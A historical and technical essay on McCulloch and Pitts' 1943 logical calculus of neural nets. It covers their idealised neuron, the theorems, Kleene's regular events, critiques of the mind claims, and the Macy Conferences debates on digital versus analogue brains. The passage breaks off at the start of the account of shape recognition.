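# McCulloch and Pitts' 1943 neural network paper and its place at the Macy Conferences

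## The authors, the problem they set themselves, and the Macy Conferences

Warren McCulloch (1898–1969) was an American neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts (1923–1969) was a largely self-taught logician. In December 1943 they published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, a short theoretical paper on the brain. They argued that a nerve cell at any moment either fires or does not, so the logic of true and false statements can describe a network of such cells. The mathematician John von Neumann soon used their method to describe the design of digital computers, and neural network researchers often name the paper as the start of their field. According to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, the paper also presented the first theory of mind to use the mathematical notion of computation that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. Piccinini's *The First Computational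 Theory of Mind and Brain* (2004) reconstructs the paper's background in detail.

### Neurons and the all-or-none law

Neurons are cells that carry electrical impulses. McCulloch and Pitts started from a simplified picture in which each neuron has a body and a long fibre, the axon, which ends on the body of another neuron at a junction called a synapse. An impulse arriving at an excitatory synapse pushes the receiving neuron towards firing an impulse. They knew of no case in which a single synapse had set off a neuron; several neighbouring synapses had to be active within less than a quarter of a millisecond. A neuron's threshold is the amount of excitation it needs to fire, which their model treats as a count of excitatory inputs. The neuron fires more than half a millisecond after the impulses arrive.

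Under the all-or-none law, a neuron sends a full impulse if its excitation reaches the threshold and none otherwise. The historian Tara Abraham credits the law to experiments from the first quarter of the twentieth century, particularly those of the British physiologists Keith Lucas, Edgar Adrian and Charles Sherrington (Abraham 2002, *(Physio)logical Circuits*). Because a stronger stimulus does not produce a larger impulse, most physiologists of the 1930s took the frequency of impulses to be the quantity that mattered.

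Inhibition occurs when activity in one group of neurons prevents or stops activity in another. Physiologists had been able to explain this by supposing that the first group raised the thresholds of intermediate cells whose impulses the second group needed in order to fire. By 1943, however, some inhibitions had been found to take less than a millisecond, which was too fast to involve an intermediate cell. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that some synapses must inhibit a neuron directly.

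### McCulloch's psychon and the closed loop

McCulloch studied philosophy and psychology at Yale, took a master's degree in psychology at Columbia in 1923, and then went to medical school to learn how brains work. He wanted to explain knowledge, including knowledge of numbers, by the physical workings of the nervous system.

In *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It*, McCulloch (1960) recalled that he began by looking for the smallest possible mental event, which he called a "psychon". He gave it four properties. It either happened or did not. It happened only if its particular cause had happened, so its occurrence implied something about the moment before. It "proposed" this to later psychons, which seems to mean that it passed the information on. Finally, psychons could combine into the equivalents of more complicated statements about their causes. For example, a psychon that occurs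 only when two earlier ones have both occurred amounts to the statement that both earlier causes were present.

By his account, he realized in 1929 that these events might be the impulses of neurons. An impulse also either happens or does not, depends on an adequate stimulus, and combines with other impulses where several axons converge on one cell.

The evidence for this early work is thin. Piccinini knows of no records of the psychon project except passages in McCulloch's later autobiographical essays, whose dates do not always agree. McCulloch's experimental papers of the 1930s do not mention psychons. Two documents from 1943 support the outline of the story. In the paper itself, McCulloch and Pitts credit the idea of treating a neuron's response as a proposition to "one of us" and date it to "many years ago". In a letter of about February 1943 to the physiologist Ralph Lillie, McCulloch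 said that he had at first merely borrowed the notation of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, to keep track of activity in nets of neurons. Neither document establishes whether the idea came in 1929.

The project stalled on closed loops. As a hospital intern in New York in the late 1920s, McCulloch saw many patients with the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The spinal cord sends signals to a muscle, the contracting muscle sends signals back, and these can go out to the same muscle again. He and a fellow intern, Samuel Wortis, wondered whether the tremor was activity circulating in this loop or whether something in the brain set the rhythm. They asked a similar question about epilepsy. They then thought of such circulating activity as a disorder. Later McCulloch wanted loops to explain other things too, such as the early stages of memory,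 anxiety, and pain that persists after the amputation of a limb.

McCulloch wrote a proposition for each impulse, labelled it with a time, and stated which earlier impulses it implied. This is straightforward for a chain of neurons. But if neuron A excites B, B excites C, and C excites A, following the implications backwards from A leads to C, then B, then A again, and the impulse in A appears to have caused itself. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, McCulloch recalled the objection he had put to himself around 1930: "one cannot be one's own ancestor". He had not yet thought of using delay. The impulse A sends now and the one it sends after the signal has gone round the circuit are different events, so the first can cause the second without paradox.

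Delay removes the contradiction, but McCulloch still had no calculus for loops. Activity in a loop may have been circulating for any length of time, so describing the present may require referring to an indefinite past. In the 1960 lecture he listed this among five difficulties that had held him up, along with the lack of a workable notion of inhibition. He said that dealing with loops would have required modular arithmetic, in which counting returns to its starting point like the hours on a clock, and that he did not know it.

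McCulloch worked at Yale from 1934 to 1941, mostly on experiments with the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne. They applied strychnine to a small patch of an animal's cerebral cortex and recorded where else in the cortex sharp electrical spikes appeared. When strychnine on region A produced spikes in region B but strychnine on B produced none in A, they inferred that the connection ran only from A to B. The work gave McCulloch maps of directed pathways in real brains, but not the mathematics used in the 1943 paper.

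### Rashevsky's group in Chicago

In 1941 McCulloch moved to the University of Illinois in Chicago. A group of theorists at the University of Chicago had spent several years writing equations for networks of neurons.

Its leader was Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist from Ukraine who had come to the university in 1934. He wanted mathematical biology to have the same relation to experimental biology as mathematical physics has to experimental physics. He answered the obvious complaint, that his models were too simple to resemble anything alive, by saying that physicists had also started with simple models, treating gas molecules as elastic billiard balls, and had refined them later. Few journals wanted such work, so in 1939 he helped found the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, which published the McCulloch-Pitts paper four years later.

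In his theory of nerve excitation, first presented in 1933, Rashevsky supposed that a stimulus produces two substances in a nerve fibre, one exciting and one inhibiting. He used differential equations to relate the rate at which each built up to the strength of the stimulus and to how far the substance already exceeded its resting level. For networks he used two quantities, *e* and *i*, for the excitatory and inhibitory effects of the incoming fibres, which together determined the frequency of impulses in the outgoing fibre. He proposed different arrangements of fibres as mechanisms for conditioned reflexes, for telling larger from smaller, and even for what he called "rational learning and thinking".

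His collaborator Alston Householder studied networks under constant stimulation in 1941. He assumed that each fibre settles into a steady activity whose intensity is a linear function of the stimulus, and worked out which steady patterns a given network could sustain. His networks included closed circuits, which McCulloch had been unable to analyze. Piccinini finds no evidence that McCulloch studied this work.

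Pitts had joined the group by about 1940, while still in his teens. He attended classes at the university without enrolling, and studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and biophysics with Rashevsky. Householder suggested a problem to him, which led to three papers in 1942 and 1943 on what Pitts called a theory of neuron networks. In a simplification that would matter later, Pitts assumed that every fibre in a circuit takes the same total time to conduct an impulse and pass it across the synapse, and he used that time as his unit. What happens in one interval then affects only the next. This let him take up two questions Householder had left open, how a circuit reaches a steady state and whether that state is stable. He also asked whether one could construct a network that produces a given pattern of activity over time, and he solved a special case of that problem.

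So the 1943 paper was not the first mathematical theory of neural networks, although it is commonly described that way. Pitts himself had already published on the subject. The paper was new in its use of logic. Rashevsky, Householder and Pitts in his earlier work had described frequencies and intensities, which vary continuously, whereas McCulloch and Pitts used logic to describe single impulses, each present or absent at a given step. They also compared their networks with the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Piccinini found no such logical or computational language in anything the group had written about the functions of neural networks before McCulloch arrived.

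### Who contributed what

McCulloch remembered presenting his ideas to Rashevsky's seminar in 1941 and meeting Pitts there. Jerome Lettvin, a medical student and Pitts's closest friend, remembered taking McCulloch to the seminar and introducing him to Pitts (Lettvin, in *Warren and Walter*). These accounts are compatible. The collaboration lasted about two years, and Pitts lived in McCulloch's house for roughly one of those years.

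Their earlier writings and remarks are the best guide to who contributed what. According to the paper, the premise that an impulse is equivalent to a proposition came from one author's thinking of "many years ago". That must be McCulloch, since Pitts was only twenty at the time of the paper. The physiology is presumably McCulloch's too. The uniform time step comes straight from Pitts's earlier papers, as does the pairing of two problems, calculating what a given network will do and finding a network that will do a given thing. The notation is adapted from Carnap, whose student Pitts had been. McCulloch therefore probably supplied the guiding idea and Pitts turned it into a formal theory, above all in the difficult part on loops. In his memoir, McCulloch said the solution depended on mathematics "of which I knew nothing, but Walter did".

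Beyond this outline, the record depends heavily on the recollections of McCulloch and Lettvin, who both made mistakes. Lettvin helped draw the figures for the paper, but he admitted that he had not understood it at the time and did not know who had contributed what. He was sure that neither author had known of Turing's work on computability, but they mention the Turing machine by name in the paper. He also believed that Pitts had come to see the brain as a logical machine before meeting McCulloch, but Piccinini has found no independent evidence for this. Lettvin gave two versions of the well-known story that Pitts discovered *Principia Mathematica* in a public library at age twelve. In one, Pitts read it for three days, and in the other, for a week. McCulloch later described the paper as having proved a result about Turing machines that it only states.

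### Purpose, feedback and the Macy Conferences

McCulloch thought of the logical calculus as half of a larger solution. In May 1943, in remarks that Piccinini quotes, he told the Illinois Psychiatric Society that physiology had failed to explain two things about the mind: that it has ideas and that it has purposes. He promised that work on ideas would soon produce results. For purposes, he pointed to "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a paper published that year by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow.

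Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explained goal-directed behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system's output returns to its input in a way that reduces the system's deviation from some state. McCulloch later gave the example of a pilot, who reaches a destination by using information about the outcome of each previous action. The information can arrive by any physical means. This account does not require the destination to act on the present from the future, which had always been the difficulty with explaining behaviour by its goal. A feedback circuit is a closed loop, so a theory of purpose required the same structure that had blocked McCulloch's theory of ideas. In the final section of their own paper, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that systems which respond to such a deviation so as to reduce it "exhibit purposive behavior". They thought that both ideas and purposes could be deduced from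 neurophysiology.

McCulloch, Pitts, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow met regularly at the Macy Conferences, ten small meetings on feedback and what came to be called cybernetics, which the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored from 1946 to 1953. Participants at a forerunner to the series, a foundation meeting in New York in 1942, heard the substance of the Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow paper. McCulloch and Rosenblueth then pressed Frank Fremont-Smith, the foundation's organiser, for a series of meetings across disciplines. Fremont-Smith already knew about the logical calculus from McCulloch, who told him in a letter of June 1942, eighteen months before his paper with Pitts appeared, that the impulses leaving a group of neurons are related to those entering it as logical consequences are to their antecedents. McCulloch first met von Neumann at a separate gathering of engineers, physiologists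 and mathematicians at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44.

McCulloch chaired the conferences. He and Fremont-Smith limited each meeting to 25 people, guests included, and tried to have at least two from every field so that each speaker would have a listener who knew his jargon. The fields included mathematics, engineering, neurophysiology, neuroanatomy, psychology and psychiatry. Pitts, Wiener and von Neumann all took part, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead was a regular member. Sessions ran from morning until late evening, and by McCulloch's account the early ones were so quarrelsome that some participants left in tears.

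The foundation published transactions of the last five meetings, edited by Heinz von Foerster, Mead and Hans-Lukas Teuber, but none of the first five. McCulloch recalled that the organisers tried recording some of the early sessions but got nothing fit to print. The American Society for Cybernetics describes an almost total lack of documentation for these early meetings, so historians have had to rely on personal recollections, which are of doubtful reliability even on simple points. Wiener wrote that the first meeting consisted largely of didactic papers, but McCulloch, who chaired it, remembered that there were no papers and that the others would not let speakers finish a sentence.

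## The neuron as a logical unit

To solve the two problems from Pitts's earlier papers with logic, McCulloch and Pitts first replaced real neurons with much simpler ones.

### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. A neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same time. This number does not depend on the neuron's earlier activity or on where the synapses lie.
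3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that time.
5. The structure of the net never changes.

McCulloch and Pitts accepted the first assumption as established physiology. They knew that the second was false, since they had just described how a neuron's excitability varies after an impulse. For a moment nothing can excite the neuron. It may then become more excitable than usual, then less, before it slowly returns to normal. They also knew that the fifth was false, because animals learn. The fourth was a guess, because experiments had not yet shown whether inhibition blocks a neuron outright or only makes it harder to excite. They chose the option that suited the calculus. Piccinini counts the fourth among the assumptions they admitted to be false, which is a little stronger than what they wrote.

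The third assumption was an approximation. Impulses travel at less than one metre per second in thin axons and more than 150 in thick ones, but thin axons are usually short, so McCulloch and Pitts ignored the travel time. They also kept Pitts's uniform time step, without listing it as an assumption. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951), the logician Stephen Kleene stated explicitly that neurons can fire only at equally spaced moments, which are the same for every neuron in the net. The calculus requires this common step because each formula relates firing at one step to firing at earlier ones.

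McCulloch and Pitts defended their simplifications with a set of equivalence theorems. For example, if inhibition only raises a neuron's threshold, one can still build a net with absolute inhibition that gives the same results, though perhaps a few steps later (Theorem IV). If a neuron adds up impulses that arrive at different times, one can send the earlier impulses through longer chains of neurons so that they all arrive together (Theorem VI). They left malfunctions out. McCulloch explained in a letter that these lead to "a theory of error" and that he wanted a theory of knowledge.

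### The firing rule and four basic units

Let N_i(t) be 1 if neuron i fires at step t and 0 if it does not. In modern notation the rule is:

N_i(t) = 1 if Σ_j w_ij N_j(t−1) ≥ θ_i, and N_k(t−1) = 0 for every neuron k that inhibits i. Otherwise N_i(t) = 0.

Here w_ij is the number of excitatory synapses from neuron j onto neuron i, and θ_i is neuron i's threshold. Each time step is one synaptic delay.

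McCulloch and Pitts drew four small nets from which they could build every other loop-free net. In each, the receiving neuron has a threshold of 2.

| Unit | Synapses onto the receiving neuron | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Two excitatory from neuron 1 | N2(t) = N1(t−1) |
| OR | Two excitatory from neuron 1, two from neuron 2 | N3(t) = N1(t−1) OR N2(t−1) |
| AND | One excitatory from neuron 1, one from neuron 2 | N3(t) = N1(t−1) AND N2(t−1) |
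| AND NOT | Two excitatory from neuron 1, one inhibitory from neuron 2 | N3(t) = N1(t−1) AND NOT N2(t−1) |

### What nets without loops can do

According to Theorem I, every net without circles has a logical description. A neuron's formula lists the combinations of inputs that would reach its threshold, with the inputs in each combination joined by AND and the combinations joined by OR. It also requires that no inhibitory input fired. This formula describes the neuron in terms of the neurons one step back, each of which can be replaced by its own formula in the same way. Because the net has no circles, these replacements must end at the input neurons, which receive signals only from outside the net.

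Theorem II is the converse. Given any formula built from delay, OR, AND and AND NOT, one can build a net that satisfies it by starting with the innermost brackets and adding one unit at a time. The net's output may come late, because every layer of neurons adds a step. Kleene later proved that a delay of two steps is always enough, although one neuron may then need very many synapses.

The list of units includes AND NOT but not NOT alone. A neuron that receives no input stays silent, so a loop-free net cannot fire in response to silence alone. By Theorem III, a formula has such a net only if it is false when all its inputs are false. A function of two inputs, A and B, can be true or false for each of their four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. Those that are false when both inputs are false number 2³ = 8: never, A, B, both, A without B, B without A, at least one, and exactly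 one. The last requires a small net rather than a single neuron.

A neuron that is always active removes the limit. Suppose neuron L excites itself, so that it fires at every step once started. If L excites neuron C, and neurons A and B inhibit C, then C fires exactly when neither A nor B fired at the step before. McCulloch and Pitts explained in a later paper, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, that such a loop, or any steady background of excitation, raises the number of available functions from eight to sixteen, the full set in ordinary logic.

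Something still has to start L. Kleene pointed out that firing can spread through a net but cannot start there, so one must either assume that a neuron is already firing at the outset or supply an input that the environment always stimulates. Otherwise, he remarked, an organism could not distinguish a period without stimulation from one before it existed.

### The heat illusion

McCulloch and Pitts illustrated the method with a known illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can produce a sensation of heat, whereas longer contact feels cold. Let N1 and N2 be the firing of the heat and cold receptors, and N3 and N4 the firing of neurons whose activity implies a sensation of heat and of cold. They required that:

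N3(t) = N1(t−1) OR [N2(t−3) AND NOT N2(t−2)]

N4(t) = N2(t−2) AND N2(t−1)

The net needs two extra neurons. Neuron *a* repeats the cold receptor's signal one step late. An AND unit produces the cold sensation when both *a* and the cold receptor fire. Neuron *b* is an AND NOT unit, which fires if *a* fired and the cold receptor did not, which means the cold has just stopped. An OR unit lets either *b* or the heat receptor excite the heat neuron.

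The table follows a cold stimulus that lasts one step and another that lasts two. The heat receptor stays silent throughout.

| Stimulus | Neuron | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Cold receptor (N2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Cold sensation (N4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Heat sensation (N3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two steps | Cold receptor (N2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
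| | Cold sensation (N4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Heat sensation (N3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The one-step stimulus produces the illusion. McCulloch and Pitts had written that with longer contact the sensation would be "only of cold, with no preliminary warmth", but the two-step stimulus produces cold at step 2, as intended, and then heat at step 4. This later heat occurs however long the cold lasts, because the expression in square brackets becomes true whenever the cold receptor stops firing. Piccinini describes the net as they intended it, with two firings in a row exciting the cold neuron rather than the heat neuron, and misses the heat neuron's later firing.

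Adding "AND NOT N2(t−4)" inside the brackets fixes the error by making the heat neuron respond only if the cold receptor was also silent just before firing. The error does not affect the theorems, since the net does exactly what the original formula requires.

McCulloch and Pitts used the illusion to argue that the match between perception and the world depends on how the neurons in between are connected. They did not claim to have found the illusion's real mechanism, and they noted that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to other nets.

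### Learning without changing the net

Learning seemed to contradict the fifth assumption. McCulloch and Pitts considered a simple case in which neuron 2 can always excite neuron 3 but neuron 1 at first cannot. Once neurons 1 and 2 have fired together, neuron 1 can also excite neuron 3 from then on. In the *Recapitulation* they used the same kind of change to explain the conditioned reflex, with neuron 2 carrying the original stimulus and neuron 1 the one the animal learns to respond to.

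Theorem VII replaces the changing synapse with a loop. One adds a neuron that fires when neurons 1 and 2 fire together and then keeps itself firing. Another unit excites neuron 3 whenever both this neuron and neuron 1 are active. The new net behaves like the original, apart from small delays, but its connections stay fixed because the loop's continuing activity replaces the change in structure.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote of this result that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Real learning, they wrote, can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, which circulating activity presumably could not. They needed the equivalence only to show that logic still describes a net that learns. It requires the designer to provide in advance a loop for every connection that experience might alter. Later work on trainable networks took up the question of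 how a net could find useful connections for itself.

### Nets with circles

Nets also need loops for long memories. Kleene estimated that, without loops, an event at age ten could affect behaviour at sixty only through chains of more than a trillion neurons. McCulloch and Pitts put the number of neurons in a human brain at about ten billion.

One neuron is enough to show how a loop avoids this. Let input neuron N excite neuron M, and let M also excite itself, so that either signal is sufficient:

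M(t) = N(t−1) OR M(t−1)

If M is silent at first and N fires once, at step 3, then M fires at step 4, and its own impulse makes it fire again at every step after that. The firing of M therefore shows that N fired at some earlier step, but not which one. No formula for a loop-free network can express this, because each such formula refers to a fixed number of past steps. The logic has to include "there is an earlier time at which".

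For larger nets, McCulloch and Pitts picked out the smallest set of neurons whose removal would break every loop. If the set has p neurons, each either on or off, it shows one of at most 2^p patterns at each step. Ten neurons, for example, have at most 1,024 patterns. McCulloch and Pitts then described how the inputs move the net from one pattern to another.

A net can store more than the figure 2^p indicates. In a ring of three neurons, each exciting the next, removing any one neuron breaks the loop, so p is 1 and 2^p is only 2. But the three neurons together have 2³ = 8 possible states. Both numbers are finite, so a net can sort its unlimited number of possible histories into only a limited number of classes. A single impulse travelling round the ring also counts steps modulo 3, using the modular arithmetic that McCulloch had lacked when he worked on loops on his own.

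This part of the paper is hard to follow, and some of it is wrong. McCulloch and Pitts admitted that lack of space had made their argument sketchy. Kleene found it obscure and discovered an apparent counterexample to their general formula. In his net, a neuron fires only if the input has fired at every step and two particular neurons were both firing at the start. As he understood the formula, it required knowing the starting state of only one suitably chosen neuron. He gave up trying to decipher the section and worked out the theory independently.

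### Turing machines and Kleene's result

McCulloch and Pitts mentioned computation only once, in a short passage at the end of the section on loops. They claimed that nets equipped with a tape, scanners and the means to move and write can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can, and that nets with circles but no tape can compute only some of those numbers. They called these results "easily shown" but did not prove them.

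Later writers took this as proof that neural nets can compute anything a digital computer can. Piccinini quotes a version from 2000 by the neuroscientists Koch and Segev. McCulloch had spread the mistake himself in 1948, when he told a colleague that the paper "shows that such nets can compute any computable number". This claim omits the tape, without which the nets are weaker.

The tape provides unlimited memory. Suppose a net must recognise when two bursts of impulses, separated by a pause, are equally long. If the net has 1,000 possible states, at least two first bursts of different lengths between 1 and 1,001 impulses must leave it in the same state. The net must then respond in the same way to a given second burst after either of them, even if the second burst matches only one in length. A machine with a tape can avoid this by recording the length of the first burst.

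McCulloch and Pitts also thought their claims gave "a psychological justification" for Turing's definition of computability. Turing had argued that his machines can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. If brains are nets of this kind, their limits would explain why people following such rules cannot do calculations that the machines can't. Piccinini objects that this argument assumes, without showing, that the limits of the idealised nets are the limits of brains, and that these in turn are the limits of people calculating with pencil and paper.

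Kleene's 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, published in 1956, supplied the missing theory of what nets can do. He called any property of a net's input history an event, and found that the events that can make a particular neuron fire are the "regular events". These are built from events that concern a fixed number of recent steps, which can be combined in three ways: either of two events happens, one event directly follows another, or one event repeats any number of times after another. "The input has fired an odd number of times" is a regular event, but the equal bursts are not.

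He proved that for every regular event there is a net that, started in the right state, signals it two steps later, and conversely that every event a net can signal is regular. He proved the converse for any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, so McCulloch-Pitts nets can do whatever any other machine of this kind can. Rabin and Scott, who developed the theory of these machines further, named the McCulloch-Pitts definition as one of the first of many equivalent ones. They also thought that finite automata approximate physical machines better than Turing machines do.

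### From firing to mind

The theorems concern idealised neurons. McCulloch and Pitts drew much larger conclusions from them, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. At any step, a neuron either fires or does not.
2. A statement that is either true or false can therefore describe each firing.
3. A neuron's firing depends on its inputs as the truth of a compound statement depends on the truth of its parts.
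4. A neuron fires only if a sufficient stimulus has occurred, so its firing is itself a proposition about that stimulus.
5. The smallest mental event, McCulloch's psychon, is the firing of one neuron.
6. Mental events therefore have content, their basic relations are those of two-valued logic, and a full description of the net would give psychology everything it could achieve.

Theorems I to III support the third premise for loop-free nets, but Piccinini objects to the fourth. He argues that McCulloch treated the formal properties of neural events as if they guaranteed mental ones. A true statement can describe an event without the event being a statement. Logic also describes circuits of light switches, which do not have ideas. Piccinini adds that McCulloch never explained how a mental state comes to be about anything. Because McCulloch and Pitts simplified their neurons to make logic fit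 them, the fit is no evidence that real brains work by logic.

The logician Frederic Fitch, whose lectures McCulloch had attended at Yale, made a narrower criticism in his 1944 review of the paper. A logical calculus needs rules for forming expressions and rules for deriving some expressions from others, but McCulloch and Pitts gave only the first kind. They had a notation for describing nets and a method for translating between formulas and wiring, but no system of deduction. The title therefore overstates what the paper contains, and so does any claim that the paper shows how a net reasons from premises to conclusions.

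McCulloch's best defence is that a neuron's firing is causally connected to its stimulus, whereas a description need not be causally connected to what it describes. If a neuron fires only when something touches the skin, its firing carries information about touch. This is a reasonable start on a theory of content, but it does not explain error, as the heat illusion shows. The heat neuron fires after either heat or brief cold. If its firing means "heat or brief cold", it is correct in both cases and there is no illusion. The response to cold is an error only if the neuron means heat alone, which McCulloch and Pitts stipulated and the wiring does not determine.

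Another reply is to give up the fourth premise but keep the idea of computation. In a later essay, *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini argues that neural mechanisms have the function of manipulating variables according to rules, and that different physical materials could realize the same variables. He counts this as computation whether or not any single impulse is a proposition, and leaves open whether it is digital. This position is easier to defend, but it claims less than McCulloch and Pitts did and does not explain why thoughts have the content they do.

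### Knowledge of the past, and purpose

McCulloch and Pitts also used the nets to argue about the limits of knowledge. A net's wiring, present state and inputs determine its next state, but the next state does not determine what preceded it. If an OR unit fires, either input or both may have caused it, and if a self-exciting neuron fires, the cause may have occurred at any time in the past. They concluded that our knowledge is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time". They saw this ignorance as the counterpart of the abstraction that makes knowledge useful. As evidence, they mentioned that eyewitnesses contradict each other and that people's memories differ from records made at the time.

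McCulloch and Pitts concluded that, for psychiatrists, "for prognosis, history is never necessary", since the present state is enough to predict the future. This follows only for someone who knows the net's wiring, its present state and its future inputs. In the same paragraph they conceded that many different nets could produce the same behaviour, so a psychiatrist who can observe only behaviour may well need the patient's history to work out the present state.

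McCulloch and Pitts's account of purpose is much shorter. They added only three examples to the definition in terms of negative feedback: the regulation of the body, appetite and attention. They offered no net or theorem for purpose, although they called both the formal and the purposive sides of mind "rigorously deducible from present neurophysiology".

The *Recapitulation* gives more detail, though it uses continuous quantities instead of the logic of single impulses. The important quantity is the gain of a feedback loop, which is the size of the returning signal relative to the original disturbance. The loop regulates only if the returning signal opposes the disturbance and the gain is below one. At a gain of one the system oscillates steadily, and above one the oscillations grow.

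An animal has many such loops, and some must be able to suppress others, because an animal cannot swallow and inhale at the same time. McCulloch and Pitts argued that this arrangement does not have to rank an animal's goals on a single scale. They described rats deprived of food and sex that mostly preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food.

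## The brain as a digital computer at the Macy Conferences

The first Macy Conference met in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946. Von Neumann opened it by describing digital computers, and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó then summarised what physiologists knew about neurons. Wiener spoke next about self-regulating machines, and Rosenblueth about purposive behaviour. McCulloch explained how nets of idealised neurons could carry out propositional logic, and suggested that memory might consist of impulses circulating in such nets. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked whether a computer could learn, or learn how to learn.

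This programme is a reconstruction, because the foundation published no transactions of the first five meetings. It comes from the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, a chronology compiled largely from much later books by Steve Heims and Jean-Pierre Dupuy. The modern edition of the later transactions, *Cybernetics* (2016), edited by Claus Pias, has the dates 1946–1953 on its title page, but according to a library catalogue they should be 1949–1953.

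### McCulloch's summary of 1953

At the tenth and last meeting, in April 1953, McCulloch reviewed what he thought most members had come to accept. In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, he said the group had "considered Turing's universal machine as a model for brains", using the calculus from his paper with Pitts. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other Turing machine from a description on its tape.

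McCulloch added that such machines could answer any question that was unambiguous and free of paradox. Taken literally, this is wrong, because in 1936 Turing had described clear questions about the behaviour of his machines that no machine can answer in every case. The comparison with brains also needs something to serve as the tape. In their *Recapitulation*, McCulloch and Pitts had suggested that lasting marks could do this, since an animal that can make them and read them later has, in effect, added unlimited memory to its nervous system. On that view, the universal machine is a model for a person with pencil and paper.

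McCulloch warned his listeners that they might find consensus "more frequently in my statement than in our published transactions". As chairman, he had watched people's faces and deliberately given the floor to those who disagreed, so the transcripts did not record those who understood and agreed. This is a fair point about the transcripts, but it leaves his reading of faces as the evidence that a silent majority supposedly accepted the calculus he had co-written.

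### Digital and analogue

In his summary, McCulloch also gives the definitions the group started from. A device is analogue if it makes a continuous variable, such as voltage, pressure or length, proportional to a number in the computation. It is digital if it represents the number by the configuration of components that each have at least two stable values separated by regions of instability. A light switch, for example, is stable when up or down and unstable in between.

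An analogue device tends to err in the last decimal place, while a digital device can err in any place, including the first. An analogue device's precision depends on how well it is made. In his 1948 lecture *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch put the usual limit at one part in a thousand and the extreme limit at about one in a million. One can estimate π to six figures by measuring a circle, but with an abacus one can compute it to any number of places. Each further place on a digital device takes the same resources as the last.

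According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the physiologist Ralph Gerard objected at the first meeting that the brain's operations are much more analogue than digital. He returned to the subject at the 1950 meeting in *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*, which fills 32 pages of the transactions and comes straight after the chairman's opening remarks.

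Some of the best evidence for Gerard's position came from his opponents. McCulloch and Pitts had written in 1943 that they believed short-term changes in a neuron's excitability depended on continuous changes in its threshold. Von Neumann told Wiener in 1946 that the nervous system was not purely digital, because it was closely connected to the hormonal system, which was analogue, and almost every feedback loop passed through both.

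In the 1948 lecture McCulloch explained how the nervous system could work reliably even though the thresholds of its cells vary. A receptor in the eye may fire in response to a single photon at one moment and ignore many photons at the next. If the next neuron fires only when several receptors fire together, most of the accidents cancel out. If each cell has an even chance of firing in any millisecond, two will fire together by accident a quarter of the time, and a hundred will do so with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This method loses information, and McCulloch estimated that the eye passes on only about a hundredth of what it receives. The calculation also assumes that the cells vary independently. A hormone in the blood could shift the thresholds of many cells in the same direction at once, and requiring cells to fire together would not remove the resulting errors.

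His other argument was about capacity. The 1953 summary reports the view that neurons could normally handle the amount of information passing through them only by acting discretely. In an epileptic seizure, most of the neurons in an area rise and fall together, and information is lost.

This argument establishes how much information a set of on-off neurons could carry, which may be far more than the rest of the body uses. In an example McCulloch gave in 1948, a nerve of a thousand axons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible firing patterns at any moment, or a thousand bits of information. The muscle it drives only adds up the resulting tensions, so it has about a thousand possible states, or ten bits.

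The all-or-none law does not settle whether the nervous system is digital. If the frequency of a neuron's impulses follows the strength of a stimulus, and the cells that receive them respond only to that frequency, the neuron is an analogue device by McCulloch's definition, even though each impulse is all or none. He accepted this for sense organs and muscles, which he described as "analogical". The disagreement was about the neurons between them. Settling it would have required knowing what those neurons compute from their inputs, and McCulloch said in the same lecture that physiologists did not know this even for the simplest structure.

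Pias goes further than McCulloch did. In an introduction quoted by the roboticist Brooks in *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, he calls digitality the common precondition of switching algebra, information theory and feedback, the three basic concepts of cybernetics. This claim seems too strong for feedback. One of the group's standard examples of feedback was the steam engine governor, an analogue device, and McCulloch and Pitts described feedback in terms of continuous quantities.

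### How a net could recognise a shape

At the first meeting, the psychologist Heinrich Klüver said that psychology had no good model of how the brain perceives form. A square looks square whether it is near or far, left or right, although it excites different receptors each time. The brain has too few neurons to use a separate one for every pattern. McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that the eye's hundred million receptors can be in 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, far more than the brain's ten billion neurons.

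They published their solution in 1947 as "How We Know Universals", and McCulloch explained it in his lecture the following year. In philosophy, a universal is something that many particular things have in common, such as squareness. For McCulloch, having an idea of a square meant computing something that stays the same when the square moves or changes size. He described two ways of doing this.

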